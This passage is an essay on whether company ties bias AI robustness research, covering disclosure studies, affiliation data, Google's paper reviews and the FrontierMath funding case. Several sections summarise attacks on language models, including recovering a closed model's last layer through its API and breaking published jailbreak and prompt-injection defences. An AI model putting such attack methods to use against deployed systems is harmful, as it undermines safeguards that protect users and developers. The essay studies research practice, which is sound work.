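The size of the effect is uncertain. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads in the house experiment suggests that declaring a conflict could have increased the exaggeration by anything from almost nothing to about $40,000. In the coin experiment, the fall in estimators' earnings was just short of statistically significant by the usual standard. People also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their estimates closer to the true value. Estimators still lost money in the house experiment, which largely avoided that problem.

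Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three later sets of contrary results, in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation, Church and Kuang found it when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

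Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside that range was a knowing lie, and feedback often exposed the lie. The coin-jar advisers had a much wider range and could plausibly claim an honest mistake. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he is defending his own work, but the designs do differ in this way.

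In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy revisited the jar-of-coins experiment using advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### Do the results apply to scientific readers?

The dispute about lying matters for robustness research because an exaggerated jailbreak is easier to expose than an exaggerated defence. A professor who exaggerates a jailbreak risks their reputation, as advisers did in some of the experiments where disclosure helped. A professor who reports that a model resisted every attack is closer to an adviser in the coin jar experiment, because if someone breaks the model later, the professor can honestly say that the new attack was not known at the time.

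The experiments used much cruder incentives than a professor faces. The conflicted advisers were anonymous, had no career to lose, and earned more when a listener made a mistake. A professor's salary does not rise each time a reader believes a number, and a professor reports a measurement instead of picking a figure, so strategic exaggeration seems less likely. Moral licensing could still influence choices made before the measurement, such as how many tries to give an attacker. A professor who has already declared a tie might be a little less careful to make those choices as a critic would.

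The finding that listeners correct too little probably applies more widely. Cain describes another experiment, with Moore, in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others from someone who wanted them to answer too low. These warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the suggestion.

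Readers of a robustness paper have even less information. If an employee of a developer reports that attacks on its model succeed 4% of the time, the declaration suggests that the true figure may be higher, but readers can't tell whether to assume 5% or 20%. Moore said in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that doctors reading clinical research have the same difficulty, and that it would be better to look at eliminating conflicts.

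Specialists may handle disclosed conflicts better than students guessing the value of coins. Cain expects disclosure to help experienced people who know how much to discount, such as institutional investors, more than home buyers and patients. A robustness researcher can go beyond the declaration and check the number of tries and the choice of attacks. A journalist or official who sees only the 4% is more like a home buyer.

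Declarations could also help by leading a professor to turn down a consulting fee that would have to be published. The experiments could not show this effect because the participants could not refuse the conflict. However, Cain warns that people may avoid the conditions that trigger disclosure, even when this leaves them worse off. If a university required declarations only above $5,000, for example, a professor could ask for $4,900.

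Cain and Banker think the most serious danger may be that institutions rely on disclosure instead of reducing conflicts. A department with a professor's declaration on file may see no need to ask for an independent co-author. But without the declaration, the department would not know it had a reason to ask.

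## Whether ties change which systems are attacked

Readers can learn from a conflict-of-interest declaration who employs or funds a study's authors, but not which models the authors chose not to attack. If ties influence that choice, researchers with a tie to a developer can be expected to attack its models less often, or its competitors' models more often, than comparable researchers without that tie.

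One of these predictions could be true without the other. An OpenAI employee might avoid publishing attacks on ChatGPT and still attack Google's Gemini no more often than anyone else does. A fair comparison also needs researchers with and without company ties who do similar work in the same years, because a mathematician who proves guarantees for small image classifiers will rarely attack a chatbot, whether or not the company that sells it pays them.

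No one appears to have published a count of attack papers that compares their targets with their authors' ties. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) comes closest, with a table of the models used in papers on hacking with AI. One team, for example, tried two closed models from OpenAI and eight open-weight models on known software flaws. But these researchers used the models to attack other software, and the table does not cover anyone's ties.

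### The same researchers at a university and at a company

Yue avoided having to find comparable researchers by comparing each researcher's own papers. Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a university and a company on the same paper. For each year in which a researcher had done so, Yue compared their papers that had more company authors with those that had fewer. In 2018, for instance, Joelle Pineau worked for both McGill University and Facebook. She published a paper with industry colleagues on deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. Her work with only university co-authors was on controlling a smart wheelchair and treating cancer in mice.

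The sample has 77,847 entries, each pairing one paper with one researcher, so a paper by two of these researchers appears twice. The citation results use only the 47,411 entries from before 2018, because Yue wanted five years of citations for each paper.

At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement received 115 citations on average, compared with 38 for other papers. Most of that gap arose because companies hire researchers who are already highly cited. Among papers by the same person in the same year, those with company involvement still received 12% to 44% more field-weighted citations, depending on the statistical method. (Field weighting divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year.) Yue calls this a conditional correlation because researchers may take different ideas to their two employers.

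Yue explains the result with a model in which each researcher has several ideas, each with a scientific value and a value to the company. A researcher at a university picks the idea with the highest scientific value, while a researcher at a company picks the one worth most to the company. But the company's better data, computers and colleagues multiply the scientific value of the finished paper.

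Suppose a researcher's best idea has a scientific value of 10, the company's favourite idea has a value of 4, and the company's resources double the value of any project. The company paper is then worth 8 and the university paper 10, so science loses from the company's involvement. If the company's favourite idea had a value of 8 instead, the company paper would be worth 16. Company involvement therefore helps most when the company and the researcher favour the same idea.

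Several of Yue's results fit this model. Company involvement made a paper 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%, and the citation advantage was larger at companies that published more research. Researchers' topics also moved towards the companies' interests. A paper with only company authors was 6.8 percentage points more likely to be in computer science than a comparable university paper, 2.6 points less likely to be in medicine and 2.3 points less likely to be in biochemistry. The last two differences are relative falls of about 53% and 74%, because few of these researchers' papers were in either field to begin with.

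In robustness research, the model would predict fewer attacks on the company's own product if the company saw them as bad publicity, and more if it wanted help finding flaws. Yue's data cannot show which happens, because each paper's topic comes from the subject label of its journal or conference. A jailbreak of ChatGPT and a jailbreak of Gemini would both count as computer science. The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they include hardly any attacks on chatbots.

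A count of targets that relied on affiliation lines would put many papers by researchers with company ties in the untied group, which would make a real difference between the groups look smaller. In 56% of the study's entries, no author listed a company, even though the researcher in question had listed one on another paper that year. People with two jobs often give only the university when they work with their university team.

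Yue's conversations with AI researchers suggest that people with dual affiliations carefully separate their university and company projects, partly because they worry about the company interfering in their university work. A professor might therefore publish an attack on the company's chatbot only with university colleagues. The professor's company papers would then contain fewer attacks on the company's models, although the professor might be attacking them as often as before.

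Companies can also block papers. Yue doubts that this explains the extra citations, because a company would block papers that hurt its business, which are not necessarily the scientifically weak ones. That is a reasonable argument about citations, but it makes blocking a bigger problem for counting which systems researchers attack, because a company has the strongest reason to block a paper about a serious weakness in its own product. If it did, a count of published papers would leave out its researchers' attack on that product.

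A later version of the study is the first chapter of Yue's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Open Science and Open Software in Firm Innovation* (2024). Its abstract again reports that companies can increase the scientific impact of a researcher's papers. Yue's CV from August 2024 lists the paper as in preparation for submission to *Management Science*.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that people who left universities altogether tended to produce less novel and less influential work after the move. Both this and the more favourable finding above may be right, because someone who keeps a university post can still take ideas there that the company does not want.

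Researchers who move to companies also publish less, so a count should compare the share of their attacks aimed at a developer, not the total number. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) estimate that moves to top companies reduce public output by about 1,000 AI papers a year, along with 2,000 in other areas of computer science. Suppose a researcher publishes ten attacks a year, six of them on one developer's models, then joins that developer and publishes five a year, three of them on its models. The number of attacks on the developer has halved, but the share is still 60%.

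### Topics in AI safety papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues studied safety research more directly in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using keywords and OpenAI's models, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories by title and abstract.

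The companies focused more on testing models and on alignment (making models behave as people intend) than on what happens once customers use the products. About 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. The gap was wider for some subjects. Universities published about two and a half times as many papers as companies overall, but on misinformation they published 53 and companies published 8. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, although filters are among the main defences against jailbreaks.

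Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives and the labs' common concern about extinction risks explain much of this pattern. Their figures fit that explanation, but another possible reason is that companies are better equipped to study models before release. The privacy and security category includes adversarial attacks, but Strauss and colleagues did not record which company's model each paper attacked, so their figures do not show whether ties affect the choice of target.

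Strauss and colleagues' data also don't record dual affiliation, because they assigned each author to a single institution. If an author listed several, they chose one of the 11 institutions in the study where possible. A professor at Berkeley and Google DeepMind would therefore count under only one of them. A professor at Cambridge and Microsoft would count only as a Microsoft researcher, since Cambridge is not among the six universities in the study. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" joint authorship between companies and universities, but that comparison would miss some professors who work for both.

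The study also left out system cards, which is sensible when studying research papers but would matter when counting which systems are attacked. Developers publish many of the attacks on their own models in system cards. A count without them could make company researchers seem to avoid their employer's models even if they often attacked those models and published the results in system cards.

Sometimes authors point out that their topic suits their employer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a proposed research agenda, recommends standards for high-level security testing and protocols for auditing AI companies. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells testing and auditing. They declare that several recommendations are "directly aligned" with Irregular's services and could expand its market, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the study's interviews and workshops. The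 recommendations may still be right, since people who test models for a living know what testing lacks. In social media research, too, authors with company ties have been found to write about different topics from authors without them, but this doesn't establish that anyone spared a particular company's product.

### Attack papers by researchers at AI companies

Some company researchers publish attacks on well-known products. In 2023, a team that included several Google DeepMind researchers got ChatGPT to repeat passages from its training data. This example can be a useful reply to people who think company researchers cannot publish anything awkward. But ChatGPT competes with Google's own chatbot, and the second prediction would lead us to expect attacks on competitors, so the example is not evidence against that prediction.

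The following year, researchers from both companies worked together on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack that recovers part of a closed model through the service its customers use. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and four at universities.

The attack uses the last step of a language model, which turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment the model could produce next. If the list has 2,048 numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker can find the length of the list, which is a clue to the model's size, by sending somewhat more prompts than that and checking when the new scores become combinations of earlier ones. The attacker can then calculate the last layer itself, up to a mathematical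 transformation.

Carlini and colleagues named both Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 as vulnerable, and both companies changed their services after hearing from them. But the results for closed models cover only five models, all OpenAI's. The researchers said these were the only commercial models for which they could get permission in advance. OpenAI confirmed that their measurements were correct, and the researchers agreed to its request not to publish the sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5.

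This case would be hard to classify in a count. A team of mostly Google employees published measurements of a competitor's models and none of Google's, which seems to fit the predicted pattern. But the team also disclosed publicly that a Google model had the flaw, which doesn't look like an attempt to protect Google. Permission explains the choice of models, but not why no permission was given for PaLM-2.

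In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Six of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic, three at smaller AI security organisations and two at universities. The team said they had chosen the defences to cover a wide range of techniques.

The 12 defences included Model Armor, a filter that Google sells, which they tested with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their attack got through more than 90% of the time. This is better evidence against the first prediction than the 2023 paper, because Google employees helped break a Google product and published the result. Two of the authors also had their own defences tested. Sander Schulhoff had proposed Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any text from outside, and Chawin Sitawarin had helped develop StruQ,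 which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in its data. Schulhoff helped organise the human attacks, which beat Prompt Sandwiching 178 times.

None of the 12 defences was an OpenAI or Anthropic product, although three authors worked at those companies. The omission could be innocent, since most of the defences came with a paper reporting that almost no attacks had worked, which gave the team a definite claim to check. Customers can also buy Model Armor separately, whereas outsiders would find it difficult to separate a chatbot's built-in safeguard from the model. But some of these authors were not outsiders. Interpreting the omission would require knowing whether the team considered testing OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards and, if so, why it did not.

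These papers show that researchers who work for a developer can sometimes attack its products in public. They can't show how often this happens, because any papers a company blocked would not be public. The three papers are also not independent, since Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and Florian Tramèr co-wrote all of them. Researchers this prominent may have more freedom than most of their colleagues.

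Carlini and Nasr both left Google DeepMind between the second paper, in 2024, and the third, in 2025. The third paper lists Carlini at Anthropic and Nasr at OpenAI. A researcher's skills and interests probably change less in a year than their employer does, so such moves could help show whether employers influence which systems researchers attack. Someone could collect several hundred of them and check whether researchers begin to avoid a company's models after joining it, and whether they start attacking their former employer's. The evidence so far is too limited for a conclusion because it covers only two people and the papers are about different kinds of system.

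### An invented count of targets

Even a complete count would be easy to misread. For example, 40 out of 200 attack papers might have an author with a tie to company A, whose model is closed.

| Papers | Tied to company A | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| All attack papers | 40 | 160 |
| Test any closed model | 12 (30%) | 115 (72%) |
| Attack A's closed model | 10 (25%) | 96 (60%) |
| Share of closed-model papers that attack A's model | 83% | 83% |

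Tied researchers attack A's model less often because most of them don't test closed models at all, not because they single it out for protection. Overall, 25% of the tied papers and 60% of the untied papers attack A's model, a gap that chance would rarely produce in samples of this size. But among papers that test some closed model, the rates are nearly the same, at 10 of 12 tied papers and 96 of 115 untied papers.

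But the company tie may itself be why these researchers avoid closed models. Suppose a professor joins A and no longer wants to embarrass it. Attacking only A's competitors would look bad, so the professor switches to attacking only open-weight models. The second comparison would then leave out the professor's papers and miss the effect it was meant to detect. Statisticians warn against this mistake, which is to hold constant something the suspected cause may have changed.

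The same figures could also come from 40 papers by people who had always preferred open-weight models. Perhaps they study a model's internal workings, which they can't do with a closed model, and A hired them for that skill. In that case the tie didn't change which systems they attacked, although A may still have skewed the field by supporting them, an effect called industrial selection.

Knowing when each tie began would help distinguish these explanations. If the tied researchers tested closed models in 70% of their papers before the tie and 30% afterwards, the tie, or something that came with it, probably changed their choices. If the figure was 30% all along, they already differed from untied researchers before the tie. Data on researchers with ties to a competitor, company B, would also help. If they avoid B's model but attack A's as often as untied researchers do, a general preference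 for open-weight models can't be the explanation.

The invented figures are weak evidence about attacks on competitors. Two of the 40 tied papers (5%) attack only other companies' closed models, compared with 19 of the 160 untied papers (12%), so there is no sign that tied researchers concentrate on A's competitors. But a paper that attacks A's model may also attack B's, so a proper test would count each target separately. Because the figure of 10 out of 12 comes from so few papers, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

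*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that any academic with a company affiliation has a conflict of interest, so researchers with ties would still have one even if an actual count found no difference between the systems they attack and those other researchers attack.

### Price and free credits

Researchers choose which systems to attack for many reasons unrelated to loyalty, including cost. Querying a closed model can be cheap. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which is not an attack paper, reports spending about $70 on access, an amount almost any lab could afford. The money came from a Swiss public research grant, with no support from AI companies.

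Attacks can cost much more. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of one small OpenAI model for $4, but estimated that doing the same to a version of GPT-3.5 would cost about $8,000. Nasr and colleagues note that the algorithm from the 2023 jailbreak paper takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string of text. At one cent a query, that many queries to a closed model would cost $2,560, and the researcher might need to repeat the attack for every harmful request.

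If price were all that mattered, university researchers with no company money would seem to avoid closed models, because they would attack them less often than company employees with generous budgets. The invented count has the reverse pattern, so a real difference in price could hide some avoidance by tied researchers.

Free credits complicate this further because they are a tie that also makes some targets cheaper. A lab with credits from OpenAI can attack OpenAI's models for free but has to pay to attack Anthropic's. It might therefore attack OpenAI's models more often than other labs do, even if its members are somewhat reluctant to. The two effects could also cancel out, and a count of targets would then show no difference.

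Free computing time has a different effect, because a lab can use it to run open-weight models such as DeepSeek's but not to call a closed GPT model. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) declares a grant of computing hours from Nvidia, alongside Canadian public funding. The researchers tested both kinds of model. A lab with less money might have tested only open-weight models, and a count of which models company-supported labs attack would then have included a lab that avoided closed models for lack of money.

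### Permission and open weights

Terms of use can also determine which models researchers attack. Carlini and colleagues measured only models for which they had permission, and a developer might otherwise have treated their attack as theft. Company employees may have to be more careful than professors, because attacking a competitor's model could lead to a dispute between two large companies. Their employer's lawyers might stop them from attacking competitors' models, which would be the opposite of the second prediction. Alternatively, employees may know someone at the other company who can arrange permission, as the joint paper's OpenAI co-author perhaps did.

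Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties, and others can later repeat a test on exactly the same model. The developer of a closed model may change or withdraw it before anyone checks the result. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that academics sometimes cannot use the largest models, and that research on models' internal workings does not require them.

The choice of open-weight models can be purely practical. For its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the engineering consortium MLCommons tried each attack with various settings on three open-weight models (Google's Gemma 2, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5) and kept the settings that worked best. The benchmark also tests that Qwen model, and MLCommons warns that this may have distorted the model's result, since it was also used to choose the attack settings. A convenient choice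 of model can therefore affect a developer's score even when nobody wants to help or harm the developer.

Open weights also make it harder to decide what counts as attacking a company. A Google employee who breaks Gemma has attacked a Google model, but this may embarrass Google much less than a jailbreak of the Gemini chatbot that its customers use. If the researchers behind the 2023 jailbreaks had tested them only on the open-weight models used to develop them, a count of attacked systems would have included no closed models from their paper, although the jailbreaks could have worked on closed models too.

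## Whether ties change how results are reported

A tie to a company could affect how a robustness paper reports its results, even if the tie did not influence which model the authors chose. Two teams can attack the same model, get the same results and still leave readers with different impressions of how safe it is. Authors decide which figure to put first in the abstract, how many attempts to give the attacker and whether to name the product in the title. They also decide whether to announce a fix alongside the flaw, which competitor's model to use as a comparison, and what to leave unpublished.

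### One attack, two papers

Suppose a team tries a new jailbreak on a company's chatbot and it works on 6% of single attempts. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of working, an attacker who makes ten attempts at a request has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰). The team could truthfully put either figure in its abstract, and its other choices could strengthen the impression that figure gives.

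| Choice | Reassuring paper | Alarming paper |
|---|---|---|
| Leading figure | 6% of single attempts work | 46% of requests succeed within ten attempts |
| Title | "A commercial chatbot" | The chatbot's name |
| Developer's fix | In the abstract | In an appendix |
| Comparison | A competitor's model, at 12% | Another competitor's model, at 2% |
| Left out | A slower attack that worked more often | Types of request on which the attack never worked |

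The 46% depends on every request having the same odds, which is rarely true. If the jailbreak always works on 6% of requests and never on the rest, ten attempts succeed no more often than one. If it has a 12% chance on half the requests and none on the other half, the ten-attempt rate is about 36%. An attacker who learns from each refusal might do better than 46%. A team reporting a ten-attempt rate should therefore measure it, as Gray Swan's tracker does with 15 attempts, rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

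The better figure to lead with depends on the attack. Someone who wants a recipe for poison can keep trying, so the ten-attempt rate describes that danger better. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to a prompt injection in an email that an AI agent reads once. But even 6% may not be reassuring, because an attacker who sends that email to 1,000 people can expect about 60 successes.

An employee of a chatbot's developer has a reason to prefer a reassuring paper about it, and an employee of a competitor has a reason to prefer an alarming one. Authors without company ties aren't neutral either, because an alarming attack gets more attention and anyone who has invented a defence would like it to look strong. A flattering paper by an author with company ties is therefore weak evidence that the ties made it flattering, unless authors without ties write differently about similar results.

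### Sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices

Medical researchers have many times compared company-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. The 2017 version of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and devices. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

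Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

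Sponsored studies drew conclusions that matched their own results less often than independent studies did (a ratio of 0.83), and this is the finding most relevant to reporting. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. The estimate comes from six papers, and its interval (0.70 to 0.98) only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

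Sponsored studies did not have worse methods by the usual checks, and they were more likely to report satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concludes that the bias comes from something the standard checks miss. For example, a company might compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one. The equivalent in a robustness paper would be to test a defence carefully against a weak attack. The defence would then look better than it is, even if a reviewer found no mistake in the measurements.

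Sponsored trials might succeed more often partly because companies pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising, which would not require any bias. But that doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored trials would fit their results less well.

I would not apply the 1.27 to robustness research. In a drug trial, the sponsor and the researchers usually both hope the product works. A professor who breaks a developer's model may embarrass the developer and become better known for it, so their interests can conflict. Their interests coincide more often in papers on defences, so the medical evidence is probably a better guide there.

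### Thresholds, timing and unpublished failures

Research on social media provides examples from technology companies, though no comparison as large as Cochrane's. For example, Bak-Coleman and colleagues noted that Meta used a loose threshold for statistical significance when it looked for benefits to well-being, but a stricter one in its joint study of possible harms to an election.

The choice of significance threshold could change the conclusion of a robustness paper. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 200 requests to company A's model and 32 of 200 to company B's. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.07. An author at A who uses a threshold of 0.1 could report that A's model was significantly safer, while an author at B who uses the more common threshold of 0.05 could report no significant difference. Readers would learn more from the two success rates and the uncertainty in each.

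Results also depend on when researchers start measuring. Twitter found that people engaged less with misleading posts once they carried notes written by other users. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that most of the sharing had happened before the notes appeared, so the effect on total sharing would have looked much smaller. Similarly, if a developer updated a filter after each new jailbreak and reported only the attack success rate after the update, its paper would leave out the days when the jailbreak worked.

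Some results are never published. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on a failed measure against hate speech. They think it more likely that failures went unpublished than that the first attempt succeeded. They have no direct evidence of this, but unpublished failures would matter because a useless measure can seem to work by chance. If a developer tries 20 useless filters and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. A paper about only that filter could mislead readers even if it reported the test accurately.

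### Google's review of its researchers' papers

The clearest documented cases of an AI company changing how its researchers described their work come from Google. These cases involved employees, but professors who work part-time for a company usually face the same kind of review.

In 2020, Google added a review for papers on "sensitive topics", including bias in its own services. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) drew on internal messages and interviews with researchers. It found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

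Shortly before the publication of a paper on systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean they should "hide from the real challenges". But the authors took out every reference to Google products. A draft had mentioned YouTube and raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results, while the published version said they could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

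Researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on understanding foreign languages after company reviewers asked them to, a source told Reuters.

The third case, the attack paper *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors and Google's reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. After the review, the authors removed passages from a draft that explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

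Nicholas Carlini wrote to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers, according to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work* quotes a passage from the email about academics writing that they have a "concern" or find something "worrying".

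A lawyer can reasonably object when computer scientists suggest in print that their employer's technology breaks the law, but has less obvious grounds for deciding whether a security researcher may find something worrying. Google did publish the attack, so comparing success rates would not have revealed the edits. Someone would have had to compare the wording of the drafts.

Three cases are too few to tell how common this was. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president, said Google's researchers had worked on more than 1,000 projects in the previous year, including over 200 papers on responsible AI. Reuters was looking for interference and may have found the worst examples, or only those someone was willing to leak. Google declined to comment on the December story, but its research executives told staff in February that they would change the review procedures before July.

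Carlini stayed for four more years, then left for Anthropic. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through". He thought scientific papers should have neither "the puff of a PR release" nor the hedging of a legal brief. He blamed Google DeepMind's leaders, praised his immediate managers and chose not to publish the details. Readers might discount the complaint a little because he was moving to a competitor, but he had made a similar one in 2021. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had given him assurances about his research that others might not get.

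A month later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding papers back. Researchers said these included papers showing Google's models performing worse and papers highlighting weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The company blocked some papers on other developers' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming "hostile", according to ITdaily's summary of the story, *Gemini Above All*. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

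If these anonymous accounts are right, the papers DeepMind published might show no bias towards Google, because DeepMind had held back unflattering results about both companies' models. Readers would know less about the weaknesses of those models.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A developer that pays for a test can also use the contract to influence what people learn about it. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support only after that announcement.

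The details came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. The exception was a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems.

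Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had kept the organisation from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch AI then clarified that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public, but that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. The contract therefore explains the late public disclosure, but not why many of the contributing mathematicians also learned of the tie late.

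Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, and o3's score may have been entirely deserved. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on it, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Readers who believed that no developer had seen the answers had no reason to consider this possibility.

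FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, but a developer could fund a benchmark of robustness to attacks on the same terms. If the developer saw all the harmful requests in advance and trained its model to refuse them, a 1% attack success rate on those requests would be weak evidence of how the model handles others. The researchers who wrote the requests might also honestly declare no competing interests, because nobody had told them who was funding the work.

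Epoch AI remained free to test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It also promised to tell future contributors about company funding and access before they started work.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss FrontierMath alongside a case in which Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversational style to a public leaderboard, but released a substantially different version to the public. They also cite research showing that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report for the same models, and that developers frequently use non-standard prompts. The outsiders' scores may sometimes be too low, since a developer knows best how to get good answers from its own model. That explanation is less reassuring for tests of resistance to attacks, because a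 real attacker will not use the prompts the developer prefers.

### Boaz Barak's criticism of xAI

A tie can also make people doubt a correct criticism. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card. Boaz Barak, then on leave from Harvard to work at OpenAI, criticised xAI on X. He wrote that he hadn't wanted to post about Grok's safety "since I work at a competitor", but that "it's not about competition". Al-Sibai, a reporter at Futurism, quoted him as calling the affair "completely irresponsible". He also objected to the model's release "without any documentation of their safety testing", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*.

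The factual part of this criticism was correct. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) found no published safety report, and xAI did not answer her questions about whether one existed. The company had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including one to be open about its risk assessments. Anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card, so Barak's job had no bearing on whether he was right that it was missing.

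Barak's job matters more when weighing the phrase "completely irresponsible", because it is a judgement. Nolan noted that Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their system cards. Publishing a report late is a smaller failing than not publishing one, but a reader could reasonably ask how harshly Barak would judge OpenAI by the same standard. That question would be fair even if he had already asked it himself.

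The other experts in Nolan's article had ties too. Samuel Marks, who called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless", worked at Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, advised xAI on safety. He did not give the test results, so his defence was harder to check than the criticism. An expert with no tie to any developer could have made the same criticisms as Barak and Marks without readers wondering about the motive.

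Barak handled the conflict well by stating it in the post itself. His hesitation still points to a drawback of such ties. Another researcher in his position might keep quiet about a competitor's real failing to avoid looking self-interested. The public would then lose a sound criticism, and nobody could count it because it was never published.

### What a fair test in robustness research would need

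No one appears to have compared how robustness researchers with and without company ties describe the same results. An organiser could test this by attacking several models, recording every attempt and answer, and giving the same records to 200 researchers, half of whom have a tie to the developer of one of the models. Each researcher would write an abstract, and judges who did not know who wrote it would note which figure came first, whether the abstract named the product and how serious the flaw sounded.

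If half the researchers without company ties led with the more alarming figure and only 30% of those with ties did, the organiser would need about 93 abstracts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Tied and untied researchers might write differently for other reasons, such as training or experience with a company's products. The organiser could control for this by swapping the models' names in half the records. If employees of company A described the same results more gently when they were attributed to A's model, only the name could explain the difference. Participants would have to agree in advance that some details might be false, and some might recognise their own company's model from its answers.

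People who know that someone is studying them may also write more carefully than usual. And the experiment would leave out the company's reviewers, who caused the changes in the Google cases. Measuring their influence would require comparing drafts from before and after review. Reuters could do this for a few papers because it had access to internal documents. A developer that wanted to show its review was harmless could let an outside group read a random sample of drafts in confidence.

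A cheaper study could use public papers. Following the Cochrane reviewers, researchers could check whether each paper's abstract agrees with its tables, and whether the two disagree more often when an author has a tie. This would miss results that authors left out of the tables, but it would not need any company's cooperation.

For new work, authors could commit to an analysis plan before the first attack. The plan would specify the models, the number of attempts, the rules for judging an answer, the comparison and the figure that the abstract will report first. It couldn't list every prompt, because a good attacker changes tactics after each failure, but it could limit the attacker's time or number of queries. Authors could still choose a flattering measure, but they would have to do so before seeing the results.

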